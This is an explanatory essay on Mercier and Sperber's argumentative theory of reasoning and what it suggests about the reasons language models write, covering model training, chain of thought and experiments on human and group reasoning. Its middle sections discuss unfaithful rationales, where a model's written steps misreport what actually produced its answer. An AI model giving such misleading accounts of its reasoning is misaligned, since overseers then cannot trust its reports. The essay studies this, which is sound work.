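# The argumentative theory of reasoning and the reasons language models give

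## What do inference, argument and rationale mean?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, the hypothesis that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could offer arguments to one another and weigh them, rather than to help individuals think alone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new kind of case. They learned to write from a vast amount of human text, much of it people giving one another reasons, and many now write pages of reasoning before they answer a question.

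Do the reasons that language models give do the job of justifying, as reasons do among people, or have the models learned only the vocabulary? Is someone who builds a case for a conclusion they already hold still inferring anything? Both questions are hard to discuss in ordinary English because "reasoning" can mean either a mental process or a written text.

### Inference and argument

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, define an inference as a process that takes some representations as input and produces a new one that follows from them, necessarily or with some probability. A person who hears a key in the lock and expects a flatmate to walk in has made an inference, perhaps without noticing. Mercier and Sperber claim that people are aware only of the conclusion, never of the process that produces it.

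An argument is a representation of some premises and a conclusion, with at least part of the support spelled out. An inference happens at a particular time, in something that infers, whereas an argument can remain on a blackboard in an empty room.

People confuse inferences with arguments because both have a "conclusion". The conclusion of an inference is its output, while the conclusion of an argument is one of its parts, usually the last line. Mercier and Sperber credit the philosopher Gilbert Harman with warning that people often confuse the steps of an inference, which are causes and effects in time, with the steps of an argument, which are logically related. A mathematician may guess a theorem first and find the middle lemma last, and the published proof is no worse for following a different order from anyone's thinking.

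Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning", or "reasoning proper", in a narrower sense than is usual in everyday speech. People hold intuitive beliefs without being aware of any reasons for them. They hold reflective beliefs for a reason they are aware of, which may concern the content of the belief or may simply be trust in a doctor or a professor. Reasoning proper requires awareness of an argument that justifies accepting the conclusion. It covers working out a convincing argument, voicing it to convince others, and evaluating someone else's argument. By this definition, defending a view one has held for years counts as reasoning. The person infers that the premises support the conclusion, but has not necessarily inferred the conclusion itself.

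Mercier and Sperber argue that every argument ultimately rests on a judgment that one thing simply follows from another, and that an unconscious inference supplies this judgment. They illustrate this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people believe that they exist and want no reason for it, but they would probably find his argument obviously good, even though philosophers still disagree about what makes it good. If Mercier and Sperber are right, no written argument contains all of the thinking behind it.

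### Three solvers and one ball

A puzzle from psychology illustrates the differences. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball together. The price of the bat is $1.00 higher than the price of the ball. What is the price of the ball? The most common answer, according to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, is 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

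Solver A lets b be the price of the ball. The bat then costs b + 1.00, so b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05. If A writes this down, the written steps are more or less the ones that led A to believe the answer.

Solver B looks at the puzzle and feels that the ball costs 10 cents. When asked why, B says that 1.00 plus 0.10 is 1.10. The sum is correct and fits the first sentence of the puzzle, but B has ignored the second. A $1.00 bat costs only 90 cents more than a 10-cent ball. More importantly, B thought of the reason after forming the belief, and would have believed 10 cents without it.

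Some real people who answer 10 cents differ from solver B, who gave a bad argument for a feeling. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Byrd reviews 59 studies by Meyer and Frederick, with 72,310 participants. One of the experiments suggests that most people get 10 cents by subtracting 1.00 from 1.10, and that they are often aware of doing so. Byrd wants more direct evidence of the steps people take before accepting that they subtract. Still, a person who subtracts and says so has given an honest account of a bad inference.

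Solver C doesn't work out the answer. A friend says "it's 5 cents", C believes the friend, and C then writes an argument that 5 cents is right. The argument might be a check (a ball at 0.05 and a bat at 1.05 add up to 1.10 and differ by 1.00). It could just as well be A's algebra, line for line, and then nobody could tell the two pages apart.

Some people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong even when told the answer. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) quotes a version from the same set of studies, with prices of $110 and $100. When Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, most still wrote 10. When they stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter 5, 23% still got it wrong. The blog's author would have liked a version that paid for right answers, in case some participants were joking, but doubts that jokes explain the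 result.

The three solvers differ in the basis of their beliefs, which is what each belief rests on, not what someone could say in its favour. A's belief rests on the algebra, B's on a feeling and C's on a friend's word. One way to find the basis is to take away a possible support and ask whether the solver should still hold the belief. If the friend admits to having guessed, and C wrote the algebra only for show, C's belief has lost its basis and C ought to drop the answer. If C followed the algebra and saw that it works, C can keep the answer, because the basis of a belief can change after the belief has formed and C's now rests on the algebra.

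Rationalization here means constructing reasons for a belief or an act that those reasons did not produce. B rationalizes, and so does C when starting to write. The term applies whether the reasons are good or bad, and C's are excellent.

People can also make an inference without being able to give an argument for it. In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues (2024) gave 300 people the bat-and-ball problem or one of two other kinds of problem, first under time pressure and then without it, and asked them to justify their answers with no time limit. They counted a justification as correct if it referred to the right logical principle. In two of the three tasks, people who reached the correct answer after deliberation were more likely to justify it soundly than people who reached it fast. So some of the fast solvers got the answer right but could not say why.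 Beauvais and colleagues take this to mean that deliberation helps people find reasons for intuitions they already have, as well as correct bad ones. This is a small set of studies, and one task showed no difference, but it gives a reason not to assume that people who can't give an argument haven't made the inference.

### How a language model is made

To judge which of the solvers a language model resembles, we need a rough idea of where its writing habits come from. Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through a huge quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At this stage it continues text and does not yet answer questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training, gives the example of asking such a model for the capital of France and getting back more quiz questions, since in the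 training text one quiz question usually follows another.

The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, including written solutions to problems, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses.

A further stage trains the model to give answers that people approve of. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers and mark which one is more helpful or accurate. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

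The training stage that matters most for written reasoning rewards correct answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the result of each attempt, such as whether the number matches or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This is called outcome-based reinforcement learning when the reward depends only on the final answer and not on the steps, which Verma compares to checking the destination and skipping the path.

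Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the whole sequence because its builders released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the Think version, they then used imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and saw gains at each step. Training the larger Think model took about 56 days, including roughly nine for the stages after base training.

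Actual training can differ somewhat from the textbook sequence. Ettinger and colleagues put some instructions and worked "thinking" text into the later part of base training, so imitation of reasoning began early. The reasoning that the Think model imitated was machine-made. For preference tuning, they curated contrasting pairs of responses, so "human approval" only loosely describes what the model learns at that stage. Companies that sell their models usually describe the process in less detail. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and diverse datasets, then went through "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with the values in the company's published constitution.

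### What a model writes, and whether it is faithful

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its final answer. A model produces its output one token at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next token, so the steps can affect the answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the thinking. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. For example, Olmo 3 Think writes out its steps first, while Olmo 3 Instruct, trained from the same base model, answers directly.

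Rationale here means any reasons a model writes for an answer, before or after giving it, so it is a wider term than chain of thought. If a user reads the answer and asks why, the model's explanation is a rationale but not part of the chain of thought, and it cannot have helped produce the answer, because the model wrote it afterwards.

Machine-learning researchers also use "rationalization", in a sense very close to the case of Solver C. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach a model to reason without paying people to write thousands of worked solutions. They had the model write a rationale and an answer for questions with known answers, trained it on the rationales that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. The model learned nothing this way from the problems it failed, so for those they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasons that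 led to it. One of their prompts contains a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" already marked as correct, followed by a line or two of reasoning that leads to that answer. They called this step rationalization, and they removed the hint before training so that the model learned from the text as if it had reached the answer without help.

On a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR brought a model with 6 billion parameters to 72.5% accuracy, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger that had been trained to answer directly. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, but argues that the method greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

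A model trained this way is not necessarily a rationalizer itself. When it gets a new question, nobody has marked the right option, so it has no given answer to work back from. Similarly, a student can learn algebra from C's page even though the page misrepresents how C got the answer.

A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. Chalmers counts chains of thought as unfaithful when they inaccurately reflect the model's internal processes, and adds that they are also likely to leave out much that mattered. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. C's algebra is correct, but it is not why C believes the answer. The person who subtracts 1.00 from 1.10 and says so gets the wrong price but reports the cause faithfully.

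The order of the words doesn't settle the question either. A chain of thought comes before the answer, as A's algebra does, but the model's internal processing may have determined the answer before the first step appears. In that case, the steps are closer to what B or C writes. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the text, such as what happens to the answer when someone changes the steps.

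## Why do humans reason, according to Mercier and Sperber?

Solver B, who felt that the ball cost 10 cents and then found a sum to match, seems to have reasoned badly, because B used reasoning to defend the answer instead of checking it. Mercier and Sperber think that defending answers is roughly what human reasoning evolved to do. In their view, people look for reasons mainly because other people will want to hear them.

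Mercier and Sperber started from two puzzles, which Sperber (2017) sets out in *The Function of Reason*. The first is why only humans have reason, which philosophers since Aristotle have treated as the power that raises us above other animals. An ability that improves thinking on every subject would be useful to many species. The second is why reason performs so poorly. Psychologists have spent decades showing that people make elementary mistakes in logic and probability, and natural selection is unlikely to have produced such a powerful ability that usually fails.

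### Intuitions about reasons

Sperber points out that plants can do without cognition because they stay put, but animals that move around have to make inferences about their surroundings. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, a summary of their 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that many specialised mechanisms make these inferences, such as one that judges how far away an object is and another that judges whether something is edible. Most of the output of these mechanisms never becomes conscious. Mercier and Sperber call an inference an intuition when its conclusion is conscious and comes with a feeling of confidence. For example, a diner might glance at a dish on another table and feel sure of loving it without knowing why.

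People have intuitions about representations, including intuitions about what others want and believe and what a speaker means by a remark. Mercier and Sperber propose that humans have a similar mechanism for reasons. Given a premise and a conclusion, it produces an intuition that the premise is a strong or weak reason for the conclusion.

This mechanism makes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" seem obviously good. People who accept the argument need no theory of why it is good, and demanding one leads to an infinite regress that comes from a paper by Lewis Carroll, as a reviewer explains in Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*. If X can count as a reason for Y only when a person has a further reason W for thinking so, then W needs a reason of its own, and so on forever. At some point people must find that one thing supports another without a further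 reason for thinking so. Mercier and Sperber conclude in the book that reasoning "is a use of intuitive inferences about reasons".

In this account, such small judgments can add up to a proof. In solver A's algebra, A just sees that b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10 gives 2b = 0.10, and just sees the next line too. A then consciously strings the steps together and accepts the result. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, say something similar about students who learn a new proof. The students must already be able to grasp each step, and they learn that these steps, in this order, lead to this conclusion. With practice, a link that once took several steps can itself become intuitive, which allows people to build longer chains.

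Reasoning deals only with reasons, but there can be reasons for believing or doing anything, so it affects thinking on every subject. Mercier and Sperber believe this is why people have mistaken it for a general faculty. Another cause is that people know when they are reasoning, whereas philosophers disputed the existence of unconscious inference until cognitive scientists found evidence for it.

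Mercier and Sperber give logic a smaller role in reasoning than many readers will expect. They regard it as a rhetorical tool that makes an argument's structure easy to see, and often makes the link between premises and conclusion look tighter than it is. In the *Replies* they separate deduction from inference with an example. Someone says that Ira is in Paris or in London, and that he is not in London. Any hearer can deduce that Ira is in Paris, but a hearer who is confident that he is not in Paris will infer that the speaker is wrong about something. Hearers can therefore make the same deduction from the speaker's words and still draw different inferences, because their other beliefs differ.

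### What it means for reasoning to have a function

Mercier and Sperber use "function" as biologists do. A function of a trait is an effect that helped organisms with the trait do better, and so explains why the trait evolved and persisted. This is "selected function" in the glossary, and it differs from the uses people happen to make of a trait. People can play wind instruments with their mouths and display tattoos on their skin, but neither use explains why people have mouths or skin.

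A trait can have several functions, and biologists can ask which one it suits best. People use their feet to both walk and run, and both abilities may have helped their ancestors. But humans put the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better than running, and Mercier and Sperber take this as strong evidence that walking is the main function of feet. They similarly claim that the features of reasoning suit arguing better than solitary thought. They accept that reasoning may also help a person who thinks alone, and that this help may even have contributed to its evolution.

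In *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, an interview about their book, Mercier and Sperber told Boyd (2018) that most philosophers and psychologists hold the intellectualist view that reason exists mainly to help individuals reach sounder beliefs and better decisions. In recent psychology this view usually comes with a dual-process theory, which divides the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 supplies the wrong answer, "10 cents", and System 2 should correct it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans have all written that System 2's main function is to correct or improve on intuition.

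In *Bounded rationality in a social world* (2020), Mercier and Sperber reject the division between System 1 and System 2 because they think reason is one intuitive mechanism among many. In his 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mercier places reasoning inside System 1. He argues that it works quickly and without effort when people find and judge reasons with others, but badly when they use it for other purposes.

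Mercier and Sperber also doubt the dual-process view that System 2's job is to correct intuitive mistakes. Reasoning can introduce new errors, and the evidence suggests that people who reason about an intuitive answer tend to rationalize it. Both sides accept that reasoning sometimes fixes a mistake, but Mercier and Sperber ask whether it does so often enough to explain why humans make the effort to reason at all, and whether this explains reasoning's peculiar features. Evans and David Over had proposed that conscious reasoning lets people deal with novelty and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber answer that this describes learning, which other animals do too.

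The linguist Salvador Mascarenhas has objected that Mercier and Sperber argue against a straw man. Psychologists of reasoning have mostly studied inference in general, including the quick inference that leads to "10 cents", and most inference plainly serves the individual. Mercier and Sperber reply in the *Replies* that they are criticizing only what some psychologists have claimed about System 2, and that their own thesis covers only reason as they define it. So the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Mercier (2011), in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a car coming fast and does not cross. The pedestrian has made an inference without considering any reasons, so the theory does not apply.

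### Why speakers have to give reasons

Mercier and Sperber argue that communication made it worthwhile for humans to produce and weigh reasons. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit, because receivers who lose by listening stop listening, and senders then gain nothing by sending. Some signals are proof of their own honesty. A deer's antlers show that it is strong enough to grow and carry them, and anyone who says "I am not mute" has proved it. Most of what people tell one another comes with no such proof. Believing all of it would make listeners easy to exploit, but they couldn't reject it all without losing most of what other people know.

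Mercier and Sperber use "epistemic vigilance" for the ways listeners guard against being misinformed. Listeners give more trust to speakers who seem competent and well disposed, and children begin to do this by the age of three. Listeners also check the message against what they already believe. Rejecting a message that conflicts with those beliefs is easy and safe, but listeners miss correct information whenever the speaker was right.

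Suppose a hunter tells a companion that the herd has left the valley, but the companion believes it is still there. If the companion doesn't trust the hunter enough to take the hunter's word for it, the hunter can point out that the droppings on the path are dry. The companion already knows that dry droppings are old, and can see that this fits badly with a herd nearby. The hunter has started from something the companion accepts and shown that rejecting the conclusion would now be less coherent than accepting it. The companion can judge this without trusting the hunter any more than before.

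Mercier and Sperber think that reason evolved for situations in which trust is not enough to get a message across. Exchanging arguments then gives the speaker influence and the listener information. Mercier and Sperber expect a kind of arms race to follow, at least in some cultures. Listeners who check for coherence push speakers to offer better arguments, which in turn make the ability to judge arguments more valuable.

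The hunter used a gesture, and Mercier and Sperber told Boyd that pointing or showing can convey a reason. But they assume that selection for reason became strong only after some form of verbal communication had evolved. They also insist that the benefits of reason go to individuals. If competition between groups had aligned the interests of everyone within a group, members could trust one another and would not need a demanding mechanism for convincing reluctant listeners.

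### Is the theory cynical about truth?

Many readers of the 2011 article took the theory to be harsher than this. Introducing a talk Mercier gave that year, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who admires the theory, said that reasoning "was designed by evolution to help us win arguments" and not to pursue the truth. Sperber later said that the theory owed much of its success to a similar misunderstanding. People took it to mean that reason is a tool for manipulating others, though they generally made an exception for their own reasoning.

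Readers who took the theory to mean that reasoning has only rhetorical goals had some excuse, since Mercier and Sperber wrote in the article's abstract that skilled arguers "are not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". Replying to commentators in the same issue, they said this was the misunderstanding they most wanted to correct. They explained that they had given more space to producing arguments than to evaluating them because the existing research did the same.

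Reasoning would not have lasted if it served only to manipulate others. If people lost more than they gained by listening to reasons, they would have evolved to ignore them, and producing reasons would have become pointless. Listeners benefit from accepting good reasons, including unwelcome ones, and rejecting bad ones. The theory therefore depends on people being fairly good at telling the two apart, which is a demanding requirement.

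Still, the concern for truth is mostly on the listener's side. Mercier and Sperber say that speakers argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe. Often that is the truth, since people who are planning something together both need accurate information, but sometimes it is not. Listeners judge soundly only when they want to be well informed. Someone with a position to defend listens to the other side's arguments in order to rebut them. When Mercier and Sperber call reasoning beneficial on the whole, they have in mind everyday questions such as who forgot to close the door, or whether to walk or take the bus. They told Boyd that presidential debates are a poor guide to how people normally exchange reasons, because neither candidate is trying to convince the other.

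### What the 2017 book adds

In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber add that people reason to justify themselves as well as to persuade others. Humans cooperate with non-relatives more than any other primate does, and they have to choose their partners carefully. They see only some of each other's behaviour and can interpret it in several ways, so they rely heavily on gossip and testimony. According to the *Précis*, anyone who depends on a good reputation therefore has an incentive to explain and defend what they did. A woman who left a friend waiting in the rain will want it known that she had stopped to help someone who had fallen. Her friend has an incentive to consider whether that is a good enough reason.

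Mercier and Sperber began to call the theory interactionist because it now covered justification as well as argument. On a personal website, Mercier treats "argumentative" and "interactionist" as equivalent names. The two functions overlap in practice, since a reason someone gives an experimenter to justify an answer could also be used to persuade another participant.

In the *Replies*, Mercier and Sperber distinguish justifications from explanations. A participant who says "I'm too tired to think" has explained an answer but has not justified it. Mercier and Sperber say that the reasons people give for their answers to puzzles probably played no causal role in producing those answers. They call this normal and generally true of the reasons people produce.

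Boyd quotes a passage from the book that offers an explanation of why listeners accept reasons of this sort. When people give a reason for something they did, they endorse that reason and commit themselves to being guided by similar reasons in the future. To listeners deciding whether to rely on them, this commitment matters much more than the accuracy of their introspection. So a justification can serve its social purpose even if it misdescribes how the belief or act came about. If a language model wrote such a justification for its answer, the rationale would be unfaithful.

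In the book, Mercier and Sperber also argue that reasoning should work differently when people give reasons than when they evaluate them. People who give reasons should be biased, because explaining why their own decision was foolish would not make them look more sensible. They should also be lazy, because finding a strong argument is hard work and often unnecessary in conversation. If the first passable reason convinces the listener, the speaker has saved the effort, and if it doesn't, the listener's objection shows what a better reason would have to address. People who evaluate others' reasons should be unbiased and demanding, because they stand to lose by accepting a bad argument or missing a good one.

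Mercier and Sperber also use this laziness to answer Jean-Louis Dessalles and Keith Frankish, who suggested in their commentaries on the 2011 article that people evolved to argue in order to display their intelligence. Someone who wanted to impress would look for the best argument available, but most people give the first decent one that comes to mind and try another if it fails.

Their position on solitary reasoning seems to have hardened over time. In 2011 they allowed that it might have helped individuals enough to count as a lesser function of reasoning. In the *Précis* they call it derivative and a by-product. Either way, they expect someone who reasons alone to behave like a speaker nobody contradicts. Mercier gives the example of a person who broods alone after a quarrel with a partner and finds reason after reason why it was all the partner's fault. A neutral friend might have pointed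 out something in the partner's favor.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that others saw reasoning as social before they did. Mercier's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who wrote in 1928 that "logical reasoning is an argument which we have with ourselves", and credits Michael Billig with drawing social psychologists' attention to the importance of arguing. Haidt had proposed in 2001 that people use moral reasoning mostly to communicate and persuade. When Boyd suggested Karl Popper as a forerunner, Mercier and Sperber named the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Stephen Toulmin as closer ones and traced the idea back to ancient Greek rhetoric. They claim as their own the evolutionary account, the place they give reason among other kinds of inference, new evidence, and a new interpretation of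 the old evidence.

Piaget's sentence doesn't explain what the inner argument is for. In their commentary on the 2011 article, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky to suggest that reasoning has the structure of a dialogue but serves individual deliberation. Mercier and Sperber asked why a tool for solitary thinking would have that structure. They argued that a computer scientist writing a reasoning program would not need to make it argue with itself, and that the reasoning programs psychologists had written by then did not do so. They concluded that the inner dialogue is a trace of what reasoning was originally for. The programs they cited were designed by hand, long before anyone trained a reasoning model.

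### The predictions

It is easy to make up a story about why a trait evolved, and Mercier and Sperber know that critics raise this objection to evolutionary psychology. Mercier replies that claims about function can be tested. Someone who suspects that hammers are for driving screws can try it, see how badly it works, and drop the idea. Likewise, researchers should be able to use a hypothesis about the function of reasoning to predict when people will reason well and when they will reason badly.

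If reasoning evolved for argument, people should be good at producing and judging arguments. They may fail abstract logic tests, where there is nobody to convince, but they should do much better when they have a real disagreement to settle. This prediction is the least useful for choosing between theories, because an intellectualist can accept it too. Mercier and Sperber include it because their theory would fail if people were poor arguers.

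Groups should also reason better than individuals, provided their members disagree and share an interest in finding the right answer. Each member's bias then does little harm, because each looks for arguments on one side and the others test them, which divides the labour efficiently. If the members already agree, discussion should make them more extreme, because they hear new, unchallenged arguments for their shared view. The *Replies* allow for exceptions, since someone may reach the right answer by luck, or be unable to say why it is right, and so fail to convince the others. Mercier and Sperber accept that the theory would be in trouble if such failures were more common than successes.

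The theory's best-known prediction is that people show myside bias when they produce arguments, but largely lose it when they evaluate someone else's arguments and have no stake in the conclusion. The bias should favour a person's own side rather than confirmation in general, so people should be good at finding fault with claims they reject. Mercier and Sperber don't count every search for confirmation as bias. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers will look for them there and not in his jacket, but he is just trusting his memory and has not started to reason.

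The last prediction is that when people have only weak intuitions about which option to choose, reasoning should push them towards the one that is easiest to defend, even if it is not the best. Psychologists call this reason-based choice, and the *Replies* list ways to check whether it explains a given mistake. If it does, people should make the mistake more often when they have to account for their choice and less often when a distracting task leaves them little capacity to reason, and other animals should not make it.

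### What would count against the theory

Mercier and Sperber rely on the match between the features of reasoning and its supposed function, so they could be wrong about either one. In the *Replies* they single out the claim that people can judge reasons against their own view objectively, and they admit that many researchers doubt it. Evidence that people are deeply biased against such reasons would count against the theory, since biased listeners would gain little from argument. The theory would also be weaker if myside bias ran through all of cognition, because the bias would then no longer indicate what reasoning in particular is for. They think this is unlikely because a similar bias in other mechanisms would be disastrous. For example, an animal that noticed only evidence of its own safety would not survive long.

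Another test in the 2011 article is harder to interpret. Mercier and Sperber predict that genuine confirmation bias should occur only in argumentative situations, but a few pages later they write that finding the bias only in argumentative settings would be evidence against their theory. The two statements are compatible if "argumentative situations" includes preparing alone for an argument, while "argumentative settings" means actual exchanges with others. But this reading makes the prediction easier to satisfy, because almost anyone who thinks about a controversial opinion could be preparing to defend it.

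Mercier and Sperber also concede that most of their predictions can be derived from other theories. They claim that their theory gives a single explanation for a range of findings that rival theories need several to explain, and that it explains why people should have a myside bias at all. This is a fair point in the theory's favour, though it counts for less than a successful prediction that no rival would have made.

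Some critics accept that reasoning has a social function but question Mercier and Sperber's account of how it evolved. *The enduring enigma of reason* (2018), an extended discussion of *The Enigma of Reason*, disputes that reason is a module, meaning a specialised and fairly independent mechanism, and that myside bias is an adaptation. It also questions the claim that reason must have evolved to benefit individuals rather than groups. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes reviewed the theory too, in a review that Sperber calls generous in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*. She finds it convincing that reasoning has a social function but is less convinced that genetic evolution fitted it to that function. Experiments on how well people argue do little to settle this, because people who had learned to reason from those around them could show the same strengths and biases.

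## How well does the evidence on humans support the theory?

Mercier and Sperber reported no new experiments in their 2011 article. They reviewed decades of findings that other psychologists had collected for other purposes, and argued that their theory made better sense of them. Many of their predictions were therefore about results already in print. Fitting results that were known beforehand is weaker support for a theory, so later tests count for more.

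### Groups and the four cards

The most dramatic result they cite comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The right answer is E and 7, but the most popular one is E and 4. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is useless, because the rule allows anything behind an even number. Only about 10% of people who work alone answer correctly.

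In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss the puzzle in small groups, and 70% to 80% of them solved it. Later studies found smaller but still large gaps between individuals and groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists one comparison in which 9% solved it alone and 50% in groups, and another in which 20% solved it alone and 63% in groups.

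Psychologists call the usual pattern in such problems "truth wins", meaning that one member who has understood the answer can convince the rest. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, a group of five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one solver. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that, so some of them must have put together an answer that no member had at the start. Mercier and Sperber report that this happens often, because several people can each be partly right and the discussion removes the wrong parts. "Truth wins" is enough to explain the difference between 20% and 63%, since a 20% solving rate in the same formula gives 59% for groups of four and 67% for groups of five.

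Mike Oaksford and colleagues suggested in 1999 that groups do better because their members just follow whoever seems cleverest. Mercier and Sperber answer with transcripts of the discussions, in which most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. They add that members would have trouble picking the right person to follow, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the puzzle. Oaksford and colleagues also suggested that people try harder in groups. But groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve, and paying people to solve the puzzle alone barely improves their performance.

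An intellectualist can accept all of this. If reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs, it should also help that person recognise other people's good arguments, and five people will think of more arguments than one. In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran use the result against the theory. They argue that if reasoning evolved for persuasion, discussion should make people quicker at defending what they already thought, whereas it makes them change their minds. Mercier and Sperber can reply that listeners gain by accepting good arguments, so the theory covers both sides of the exchange. That is fair, but it means that both theories predict that groups will do well. The argumentative theory has the advantage in explaining why the same people fail when alone. They can follow the objection to choosing E and 4 once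 someone raises it, and an intellectualist has to explain why they so rarely raise it themselves.

### When discussion does not help

Massolo and colleagues tested groups of Argentinian students on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The students had to judge whether each conclusion followed logically, regardless of its truth. In one item, the premises were that no writers are actresses and that some actresses are famous women, and the conclusion was that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could both be true even if every writer were a famous woman. People tend to accept such arguments, a tendency called belief bias.

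In the first study, 119 students worked alone and 120 worked in groups of three to five. The groups got an average of 6.07 out of eight syllogisms right, compared with 5.70 for the individuals. All of the improvement came from the valid arguments, where the groups scored 81% and the individuals 68%. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the groups did worse, scoring about 50% compared with 61% for the individuals.

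If 61% of individuals judge an item correctly, nearly every group of four will include someone inclined to give the right answer. Groups often got the item wrong anyway, so it is unlikely that they failed because everyone believed the conclusion and nobody argued against it. A better defence of the theory is that the question had only two possible answers, so many of those who were right may have guessed and had no argument to offer.

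Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), looked more closely at a second sample of 115 students in 24 groups. They conclude that "truth wins" best describes the groups' answers, since it fitted 79% of them. But a rule that requires two correct members fitted 77%, and one that requires two-thirds of the members to agree fitted 69%. The rules mostly predict the same answers, because in most groups several members had been right from the start. Cases where only one member had been right are more informative, and in those the group reached the correct answer 27% of the time.

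In their other study, 111 students judged syllogisms with conclusions for or against abortion. Accuracy rose from 67% alone to 77% in groups, and was 73% when the students worked alone again. Here the two-thirds rule fitted better than "truth wins". But 92% of the students supported abortion rights, so few groups can have contained a real opponent, and the theory predicts the largest gains in groups that disagree.

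The benefit of discussion extends beyond students and logic puzzles. A 2016 review by Mercier describes gains among five-year-olds, ten-year-olds, Japanese students and adults in a traditional Maya community, and in tasks such as detecting lies, forecasting political events and making medical diagnoses.

### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

A sharper test keeps the argument the same and changes only whose it appears to be. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) gave people reasoning problems and asked for an argument for each answer. The participants then evaluated other people's arguments about the same problems, except that one argument presented as someone else's was actually their own.

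The method depends on an effect called choice blindness. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains that when researchers misreport participants' earlier answers to them, the participants often don't notice, and some then defend the opposite of an opinion they gave a few minutes before. People seem to rely partly on outside cues to decide whether an opinion is theirs.

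Among participants who believed their own argument was someone else's, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected it. They were also more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer. This shows they could see the flaw but had not looked for it when they took the argument to be theirs. Mercier and Sperber predict this result because they think people put little effort into checking their own arguments and are more demanding of other people's.

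Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reports, though, that about half of the participants noticed the trick and that the researchers left them out of the analysis. The people who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so the result describes the less attentive or less able half. A sceptic could say that these people weren't attending closely to either task.

Another difficulty is that participants who think their own argument is a stranger's also think they gave a different answer. They may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that supposed answer, which would be myside bias in a listener. Loyalty alone would lead people to reject good and bad arguments equally often, but they rejected the bad ones more often.

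This result is the hardest one here for the intellectualist to explain, because lack of ability can't account for the same person missing a flaw and then finding it. An intellectualist could still reply that people who have already thought about a question have some reason to trust their answer and save their effort for checking new claims. Mercier and Sperber also explain the laziness by saved effort, but they add that a listener will usually supply the objection. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to test whether people check their own arguments less when they expect a listener to answer back than when they know nobody will.

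### Arguing for one side

There is plenty of evidence that people look for reasons that support their own views. In 1980 Asher Koriat and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People who had to list reasons for their answer were as overconfident as people who listed nothing, while people who had to list reasons against it were much less overconfident. Mercier and Sperber conclude that asking for supporting reasons made no difference because people had already been finding them without being asked.

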